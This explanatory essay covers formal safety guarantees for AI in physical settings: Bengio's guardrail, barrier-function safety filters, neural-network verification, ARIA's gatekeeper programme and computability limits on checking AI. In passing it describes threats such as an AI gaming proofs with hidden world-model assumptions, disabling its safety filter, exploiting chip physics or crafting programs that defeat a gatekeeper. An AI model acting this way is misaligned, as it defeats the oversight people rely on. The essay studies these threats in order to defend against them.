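Here τ is a theory and D is the data. P(τ), the prior, is how plausible the theory was before the data, and P(D | τ) is how probable the data is under the theory. The result, P(τ | D), is the posterior. The method ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk of an action is the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories.

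Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true risk. The result holds even if the data source keeps changing, as it would around a factory that changes its surroundings.

Suppose there are three theories about the steel plant's vapour:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of serious harm |
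|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | One in a million |
| Irritant | 9% | One in 1,000 |
| Slow poison | 1% | One in 2 |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.5%. If α is 2%, the method drops the poison theory and gives a risk of 0.1%, lower than the average. If α is 0.5%, it keeps that theory and gives a risk of 50%.

The theorem requires a much smaller α than either. If the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000 and the developer accepts a δ of 1%, α must be below one in 100,000. But at that threshold, a far-fetched theory with a posterior of one in 50,000 could block the vapour, or almost anything else. The developer also can't know the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory is true, and so can't be sure that α is small enough.

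An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows the same trade-off. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, up to 25 times in a row, and died in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a very small α, the agent rarely died but earned little, because the method rejected almost every action. With a large α, it died often. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted any action with up to a 10% risk, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

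The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list. If every theory about the vapour leaves out the enzyme that turns it into a poison, even the most pessimistic theory underestimates the danger. The paper leaves other problems open, including how to calculate the posteriors for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

### Bengio's proposal in 2025 and 2026

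Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop these ideas. Its planned "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely an AI agent's actions are to cause harm and block those that are too risky, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Patriquin reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) that a year after the launch, LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't decided on its eventual product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for existing models.

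The theory has moved on too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior and has no goals of its own. The guardrail uses the network's estimate of the risk, which averages over theories, in place of the most pessimistic prediction. This raises a new worry, that training might accidentally produce a network that systematically hides danger. The main theorem limits the probability of that:

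P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. But nobody can calculate either number directly, and experiments could show that a proposed R is too small but never confirm that it is large enough.

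Bengio said in an April 2026 interview that the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees (Wiblin, 2026). Critics doubt the method would be as solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) itself describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

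For a steel plant, the theorem's most important limit is that it measures danger by the posterior, meaning what one could reasonably expect from the available data, and not by the real world. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data is enough to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes, which would include an untested vapour that turns out to be poisonous.

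Small risks can also add up. The guardrail assesses each output by how much it raises the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A rise of 0.01 multiplies a small probability by about 1.01. If a thousand outputs each caused that rise and the rises added up, they would multiply the probability by about 22,000, turning one in a billion into one in 45,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit for the whole run, and suggest dividing it among the outputs. A plant that acted once a second for a century would have to divide that limit among about three billion outputs.

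## Proving that a machine's controller obeys the rules

The physics of braking is simple and engineers can measure a robot's brakes, so nobody has to estimate from data how the robot moves as it brakes. The developer can therefore give the regulator a mathematical proof, only a few lines long, that the controller obeys a rule about braking.

### A robot that brakes in time

The warehouse proof required finding the worst case and doing the arithmetic for it, which gets difficult when a machine can move in many ways. A more general method is to find a quantity that is positive only while the machine is safe, and then show that the controller can always keep that quantity from falling.

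Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a person who is standing still. The distance between them is d, the robot's speed is v, and full braking takes a metres per second off its speed every second. Define

h = d − v²/(2a)

The last term is the robot's stopping distance, so h is the gap that would be left if the robot braked fully now. A robot with better brakes than the warehouse robot's, say a = 4, moving at 2 metres per second needs 4/8 = 0.5 metres to stop. If the person is 3 metres away, h is 2.5 metres.

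While the robot brakes, d shrinks at the rate v, which lowers h. But v falls at the rate a, so the stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at the rate 2va/(2a) = v, which raises h. The two changes cancel, and h stays constant. Since d can't be smaller than h, a robot that starts braking while h is positive stops with the person still h metres away. If the brakes are stronger than the developer promised, h rises and the robot stops farther away.

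The controller may therefore drive the robot in any way while h is positive, as long as it brakes fully before h reaches zero.

Real robots need time to react, and people walk. Let T be the longest delay before the brakes start to work, and w the fastest speed at which a person might walk towards the robot. If the robot doesn't speed up during the delay, the formula becomes

h = d − (v + w)T − v²/(2a) − wv/a

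The second term is the combined distance the robot and the person move during the delay, and the last is the distance the person moves while the robot brakes. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a walking speed of 2 metres per second, the terms are 0.8, 0.5 and 1 metre, so the robot has to start reacting when the person is at least 2.3 metres away. Most of that distance comes from the person's movement. For someone running at 6 metres per second, the distance would have to be 5.1 metres, so a robot designed for walkers could still be moving when a runner reached it.

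The proof leaves out a lot. Braking this hard can make a crate slide off the robot if friction between them is less than about 0.4 of the crate's weight. The robot may also stop in front of a fire exit. The formula also doesn't represent what the robot is building or carrying, so the proof would still hold if the robot were delivering parts of a weapon.

### Barrier functions and other certificates

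Engineers call a quantity like h a barrier function. It must be negative in every state that breaks the rule and positive when the machine starts, and wherever it reaches zero, the controller must have an action that keeps it from falling further. If the controller always takes such an action, h never becomes negative, so the machine never breaks the rule. This proof doesn't require simulating the machine's path, and it holds however long the machine runs, provided that the world model, including its description of the brakes and sensors, stays accurate.

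In practice, controllers usually limit how fast h can fall, tightening the limit as h gets smaller, instead of braking hard when h reaches zero. If h starts positive and never falls faster than κh per second, for some fixed positive number κ, then after t seconds it is still at least its starting value times e^(−κt), which is always positive.

The machine can therefore have two controllers. A planner, which may be a huge neural network or a superintelligent system, proposes each action. A small filter checks whether the action would keep h positive and, if not, applies the brakes instead. The developer has to prove only that the filter and the brakes work.

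The hard part is finding h. Using the distance d itself would fail the third condition, because if the robot is 10 centimetres from a person and moving towards them at 2 metres per second, no available action stops d from falling to zero. The formula for h has to account for everything that could lead the machine into danger later. For a robot arm with seven joints, that includes at least seven angles and seven speeds.

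A Lyapunov function shows that a machine will settle into a desired state. It is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the machine gets there. For example, the energy of a weight on a spring is a Lyapunov function when friction drains it until the weight hangs still.

The method can also bound the probability of danger. Suppose a quantity is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never rises on average, whatever the controller does next. If it starts at 0.001, the probability that the machine ever reaches a dangerous state is at most 0.001. This bound assumes a correct world model, whereas the per-step guarantee (1 − ε)ⁿ shrank towards zero because it allowed for a new error in the model at every step.

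Proofs of this sort can be combined. When two robots drive towards each other, each can keep a gap long enough for both to stop, provided the other brakes too. At 2 metres per second each, they need 1 metre between them, plus the reaction distance. A factory with 1,000 robots has about 500,000 pairs, and the same short proof covers all of them. This works because the engineer knows how a pair of robots can interact. If no engineer anticipated that the vapour from one machine could react with the waste from another, neither machine's proof covers the result.

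Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The braking proof reaches level 10, which requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. From level 6, a search would cover every case if it ran forever, and at level 8 its operators also know how much remains unsearched after a limited time. Level 9 requires a true upper bound on the probability of failure, and it includes proofs that nobody could read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 good enough for formal proofs because people have to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

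That is why Ammann is interested in neural certificates, which are barrier or Lyapunov functions that a neural network learns. Training starts with a guess at h. A verifier looks for a state in which one of the conditions fails, and the network trains on that state. This repeats until the verifier proves that no such state exists. AI does the computationally demanding search, so the checker can stay small.

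Checking takes less computation than searching, but it can still take a lot. If h is itself a neural network, the checker has to prove that h meets its conditions at every point in the machine's range of states. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such problems with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Another problem concerns the stability of a drone that moves in only two dimensions, and its network has 275 parameters. Even there, a second small network approximates the drone's physics, so a proof applies to the approximation rather than to the drone itself.

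### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

The filter makes it unnecessary to verify the planner, at least for collisions. But h depends on d, the distance to the nearest person, and the robot may estimate d with a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network mistakes a person for a coat stand, the filter uses the wrong value of d.

Researchers most often check for robustness. A verifier takes one image that the network labels correctly and tries to prove that the label stays the same under any pixel change within a small limit. This is useful against tampering and noise, but it applies only to images almost identical to the one chosen. The developer would like to prove that the network notices a person in every possible image of a person, but nobody can specify which images those are.

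Some networks have inputs with a clear meaning, and for these the properties can be closer to real safety rules:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is right for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Wear on aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates of remaining life move in the right direction as readings change |
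| Control of a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Power flows and voltages stay within tolerance |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to pixels leave the label unchanged |

Most of these networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each gives at most 1, so this only shows that y is at most 2. The verifier can complete the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit gives 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and y is again at most 1.

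Each split can double the number of cases. The aircraft network has 300 units, so in the worst case a verifier would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers use tight bounds to avoid checking nearly all of them.

No known method verifies every network quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has a method that is always fast. One such puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list of conditions like "A or B or not C". If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when that condition fails and 0 when it holds. With one unit for each condition, and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1, the puzzle becomes a question about whether a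 network can produce a certain output. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly too. The competition includes 100 networks built this way because the people who made them know the right answers and can use those answers to find bugs in the verifiers.

One bad input is enough to show that a network breaks a rule, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but a proof that the network obeys the rule may have to cover a vast number of cases. Most complexity theorists believe that some true statements that a network obeys a rule have no short proof. If so, even a superintelligent system couldn't find a short proof of those statements.

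That is the worst case, and the problems engineers care about are often much easier. The best verifier in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main part, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. This is weak evidence about networks in general, because a set of problems counted in the main part only if at least half of the teams voted for it.

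Making networks easy to verify also lowers their accuracy. One benchmark uses image classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to verify. The most accurate of them labelled 85% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label was both right and robust for only 60%. For 14%, it found no answer within 1,000 seconds.

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network as the largest a year earlier. Companies mostly keep the sizes of their leading AI models secret, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had a trillion in 2025, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The competition includes transformers, the type of network behind language models,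 but in one set of problems they have at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because their makers shrank them to make verification feasible. Another set, which mixes transformers with other networks that generate images, goes up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

For language models, choosing a property to verify is at least as big an obstacle as the model's size. One set of verification problems concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when asked. A language model turns each question and many rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier checks that a small second network, with 4,000 parameters, correctly classifies every point in a box around these points. The language model itself remains unverified, and an unusually worded question may fall outside the box.

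A network that steers a machine is harder to verify than one on its own, because each output changes its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to verify such networks. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car following another at 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the verifier must prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds. The initial speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second. Sasaki and colleagues write that verifying networks inside physical machines "remains a key challenge".

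The developer can rely less on any one network by using different sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss the person once in a million encounters. This calculation is common in safety engineering, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for AI. But the failures may not be independent. For example, thick smoke in a steel plant could blind both sensors at once, and then the true rate might be close to one in 1,000.

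Verifiers are also programs and have bugs. In 2026 the organisers of the neural-network competition counted 94 answers from one tool as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, 58 from another, and one from the winner. A false claim that a network is safe can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also treat numbers as exact, while real computers round them, and this can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, the regulator would have to trust the whole verifier, which is far more than a few hundred lines of code.

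### Verified software in physical machines

The filter protects people only if the computer runs it as written and the planner can't switch it off. Formal verification has its best record on this kind of problem. A decade ago DARPA, the US military's research agency, put verified software into real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. The software included seL4, a microkernel, the small program at the core of a computer that controls what every other program may read or change. According to Ammann, the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

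The robot needs a microkernel like this, which could run the planner in one compartment and the filter in another, with a proof that nothing the planner does in software can alter the filter. Such a proof would be useful even if the planner were superintelligent, because a correct proof covers every program the planner could write, including ones no human would think of.

The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as designed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row rapidly can flip bits in the next row. A superintelligent system would presumably be good at finding such weaknesses. Also, a proof that nobody can hack a helicopter doesn't limit where its pilot can fly it.

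The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers published the proof in 2009, and they estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and probably more, since proofs have tended to get disproportionately harder as systems grow. Few companies would pay for that much work on factory software that they revise every month.

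### Whether finding proofs is still the bottleneck

AI is quickly changing how much work this takes. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write a new neural-network verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second out of 13 in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that university teams had been improving for years, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it in the main part.

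AI has also proved things that people had failed to prove. In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up one such proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places. The standard methods take around n² and n³ steps, and researchers had widely assumed that no method could lower these exponents. The paper lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof. She and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

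With AI doing work like this, the need for expert labour is unlikely to keep proofs about factory controllers impractical. Most proofs about software are long and tedious, but they need far less originality than solving a famous open problem. A particular network may still have no short proof of safety, but the developer can often avoid this by choosing a design that is easier to verify, such as a filter with a simple formula.

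However, the developer's claim is harder to state than the 3SUM result, which fits on one line. Mathematicians agreed on what that result meant long before anyone had a proof. For the steel plant, someone first has to write down the rules and the world model, and a proof is useless if these are wrong. Ammann says of her own programme that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully.

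Suppose the developer asks an AI system for a model of the warehouse and a proof that the robot never hits anyone. The system could supply a model in which nobody enters the aisles. The proof would then be short and correct, and any checker would accept it. A person would notice that assumption, but might miss a similar one on page 4,000 of a model of a steel plant. A reward for finished proofs might be enough to make a system do this, even without bad intentions.

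Dalrymple and colleagues suggest isolating the AI that finds proofs. It would train only on mathematics and computer science, and it could do nothing but submit statements to a proof checker. It would therefore know little about people and have few ways to affect them. This looks like a sensible precaution for the proofs, but it doesn't help with the world model, which only a system that knows a great deal about the world could write.

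Before the 3SUM result, researchers had relied on the old assumption for decades and had derived many other results from it. Engineers make similar assumptions about codes, for instance that nobody can forge the signature on a command to a robot. Such an assumption may be reasonable because the best human experts have tried to break the code and failed, but their failure is weaker evidence when the opponent is a system that is better at mathematics than they are.

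### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious public attempt to apply such proofs to AI in the physical world is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme before Ammann, set out the original plan in early 2024. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

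The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. The work had three parts, each starting from existing AI models. In the first, a model would help experts write a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, along with the safety rules. In the second, another model would search for proofs that a proposed controller obeyed those rules, and a verified checker would check the proofs. In the third, training would turn a powerful AI model into a controller that was easy to verify.

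ARIA wanted to show by the end of the programme that this worked in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials. The controller would have to come with a guarantee and outperform existing operations, and the potential value would have to be in the billions of pounds.

Dalrymple hoped that such a demonstration would change international politics. If countries think that safe AI will take 30 years to develop and deliver only 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, each has a reason to race ahead. He estimated that if they instead expected the work to take less than 15 years and bring in more than 5% of those profits along the way, they could agree to use the most powerful AI only with safety guarantees. No country would then gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. These figures come from a simplified model of the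 countries' choices, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's chief executive agreed.

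The £18 million went to the programme's other main project, a set of open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs. One part is a kind of database where many AI agents could work on the same proof at once. It would accept a theorem only after checking it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many connections in these systems once used dedicated wires but now run over the internet, where AI is making skilled attacks easier. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to take over as ARIA's chief executive.

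ARIA later also cancelled its planned funding call for physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. It explained on the web page of Ammann's programme that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. This matters for the developer's guarantee because a gatekeeper limits only the AI systems behind it and gives no protection against a system that somebody else runs without one.

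Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann's new thesis of May 2026 shifts the programme's aim to making society more resilient, because international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to be reached in time. Verified firewalls would make it harder for any AI system, whoever built it, to take over a power station. That would improve safety by making one route to disaster harder, but it would not give the regulator the assurance it asked for, which is an upper bound on the chance that the developer's own system will cause a disaster.

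ARIA never tried to build the full system, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers can't work. But the programme also hasn't demonstrated what it set out to, a powerful AI running something like an electricity grid under a proven safety limit. ARIA's already funded smaller projects on physical systems are continuing, including one on supply chains for medicines. As the tools mature, Ammann still wants to extend them to energy, transport and industrial processes. She has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, when the programme is due to end.

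## What computability theory rules out

ARIA narrowed its programme for practical and political reasons, but some researchers think that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system even with unlimited money and time. They base this on mathematical proofs about computer programs. Their arguments go back to Alan Turing, who asked in 1936 whether one algorithm could tell, for every program, if it will ever stop.

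A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops, while one that counts upwards until it reaches a negative number never does, at least on an ideal computer with unlimited memory. It is hard to know whether many other programs stop. If a program does stop, we can find out by running it, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never.

Suppose an algorithm, D, takes the code of any program and an input, and always correctly determines whether the program would stop on that input. We could then write a program, G, that takes a program's code and uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. If D outputs yes, G runs forever. If D outputs no, G stops. When we run G on its own code, it runs forever if D outputs that it stops, and stops if D outputs that it runs forever. D is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

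This question, the halting problem, is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. We may still be able to answer it for a particular program, as we just did for the two counting programs.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable too. One example is whether a program answers "4" to "2 + 2". Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then answers "4". The new program gives that answer exactly when M stops on w, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program answers "4" would solve the halting problem. A similar argument works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

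Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines or contains a command to a motor. An algorithm can answer these questions by reading the code. Engineers use this to make programs easy to verify, by requiring the code to be written in a form that guarantees good behaviour.

### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. It assumes, in the developer's favor, that harm is perfectly defined and that the checker can study a program for any finite time before anyone lets it act on the world.

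The proof that no checker can judge whether every program is harmful uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T and an input I. HaltHarm runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out a procedure that harms people. It reaches the second step only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I. A checker that could tell whether any program harms people would therefore also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

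Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system can run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute whether such a system is safe to release, and that any practical check will have some error rate, however small. They also reject the usual remedy of verifying only a restricted class of programs, because they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't work under such restrictions.

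CSER, the Cambridge research centre, replied that developers don't have to judge every program. No algorithm can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and CSER doubts that a system would need to run them to be intelligent. People could work through any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they work through.

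The developer may not need that restriction. The warehouse robot's planner could run any program, because the filter applies the brakes whenever the planner's command would lead to a collision. The proof about the filter doesn't depend on the planner's code, so nobody needs to predict what the planner will compute. In the terms of Alfonseca and colleagues, the planner can run T, but it can't carry out the harmful procedure that comes next if that procedure consists of driving into someone.

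Computability theory still limits checkers, because a checker that always gives an answer and never passes a dangerous program must reject some safe ones. The unavoidable errors can therefore all be false alarms, which are expensive for the developer but not dangerous. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the containment theorem and several newer results of the same type to argue that no general procedure can certify alignment, but accepts that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

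CSER acknowledges that its reply has a limit, because a complicated program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees. Alfonseca and colleagues are also right that a wide range of tasks makes the developer's job harder. A filter for collisions is simple, but a filter for everything a climate programme might do to the biosphere would need a specification and a world model that nobody has.

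### Rules that begin with "never"

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes more precisely what a checker can and can't do. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can take any amount of time but must base every verdict on finite evidence that a machine can check. The main rule is that a program must never open a certain safe.

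If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, anyone can confirm the violation by running it for 5,000 steps. But a billion steps without opening the safe don't confirm that it will stay shut. For some programs, we can prove that it will. Pérez-Acle shows that no method of checking evidence can confirm every program that keeps the safe shut without also confirming some program that opens it. This is because a program could search for a solution to an arbitrary puzzle and open the safe only if it finds one. The safe then stays shut exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and the puzzle can be an instance of the halting problem.

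Other rules are worse:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets you are given | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |
| Don't open the safe in the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

In the secret example, if one run of the program publishes a line that the other hasn't, the other run may just be slower. In the customer example, we can't infer from an answer today whether the next customer will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

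Evidence can confirm compliance with a rule in every case only if a finite record of what the program has done can show that it complied. "Sound an alarm before moving for the first time" is such a rule. Pérez-Acle advises phrasing requirements this way where possible. The regulator can do this for alarms and inspections, but cannot rephrase "never destroy the biosphere" as something the system can do once to comply.

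The difficulty arises even with a short program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below four billion billion, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program, even though it is only a few lines long and easy to read. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, it passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program, which opens the safe if it finds a square number of at least one million, failed at step 1,001.

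AI is changing which of these programs people can certify. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture in September 2026. It proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Primes qualify because they have one factor, but so do some non-primes, such as 12 (2 × 2 × 3), so the proof isn't enough to certify the program.

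The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed, is true exactly when a certain inequality holds for every whole number above 5,040. A program could therefore check these numbers one by one and open the safe if it found an exception. Nobody could have certified that this program would keep the safe shut until 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and the organisations behind the proof language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in Zvi (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

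So the fact that nobody can certify a program today is weak evidence that it is dangerous. But better mathematics will never give the gatekeeper a sound method that certifies every harmless program. For any sound set of checking rules, there is a program that searches for evidence, acceptable under those rules, that it is itself harmless, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rules certified this program, it would open the safe, and the rules would be unsound. Sound rules therefore never certify it, so it searches forever and does no harm. Anyone who knows that the rules are sound can see that the program is harmless, but the rules can't establish it. Panigrahy and Sharan use the same kind of self-reference to show that an accurate and trusted system must fail at some task that people can do.

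### The price of a time limit

If a program may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can find out whether it opens the safe by running it for T steps in a sandbox, a sealed environment where opening the safe has no effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can be much faster. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Any checker that finishes well within T steps is wrong about this program.

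He also tested this with eight checkers and eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven included one that ran the program for half the time, one that searched its text for the forbidden command and one that flipped a coin. Each of the seven was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it.

Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a gatekeeper could run any program until it repeats an earlier state, after which it can do nothing new. But a computer with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to run through.

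Running the program is even less practical for a factory. Pérez-Acle's safety rule concerns one run with one fixed input, but a factory's controller responds to its sensors, and a single sensor that reports "yes" or "no" once a second can produce 2³⁶⁰⁰ different sequences in an hour. The braking proof covered every sequence without running the controller. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof applied to only one controller, which had a convenient formula.

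Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Only 1.6% ever opened the safe, and most of those did so within a few steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, one of 16 steps missed 2.9% and one of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The problem is therefore rare among random programs, and Pérez-Acle calls it adversarial rather than typical.

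This is only mildly reassuring for the developer, because a superintelligent system doesn't write its programs at random. It could get something past the gatekeeper by writing exactly the programs on which the gatekeeper fails.

The gatekeeper can still be safe if it rejects some safe programs that it doesn't have to admit. It needs a list that contains every program it must admit and no program that breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if an algorithm can decide membership in such a list. The Linux operating system already has such a gatekeeper, which lets a program extend the core of the system only if it can prove the program safe. For the factory, the list could consist of all controllers that come with a barrier function and a proof that a small checker accepts.

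A crude list of permitted machines excludes many safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a list that admits only machines containing no forbidden action. It included 72% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47% of those with five. Still, a developer who needs only one good controller for a steel plant can use such a list even if it excludes most of the safe ones.

### Machines that always stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety into a system from the start instead of checking the finished system. The method starts with a small set of parts that have been proved safe and combines them only in ways that preserve safety. Every system built this way is also safe, and there are infinitely many such systems.

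A neural network with a fixed number of layers, for example, always finishes because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is always L bits long, one could run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and use a "judge", a program that encodes people's values, to approve or reject each output. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, but testing every input is hopeless in practice, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

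The more practical version runs the judge only on the output the network produces. If the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a default output that the judge is known to accept. This works for any model that always stops, but it fails when the model runs in a loop, as an AI agent does, because the judge approves single outputs and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the system into a final state. They suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps, which a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would reach in about two weeks. They also suggest having about 32 final states, few enough for human experts to study each one.

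Melo and colleagues say that this makes alignment decidable without making any system aligned, and that the main difficulty is writing the judge. For the steel plant, the judge would have to know what each command does to the river, so it would need the whole world model. A program's effects can also continue after it stops. A program that opens a valve and ends one second later meets the requirement, even though the aquifer keeps draining.

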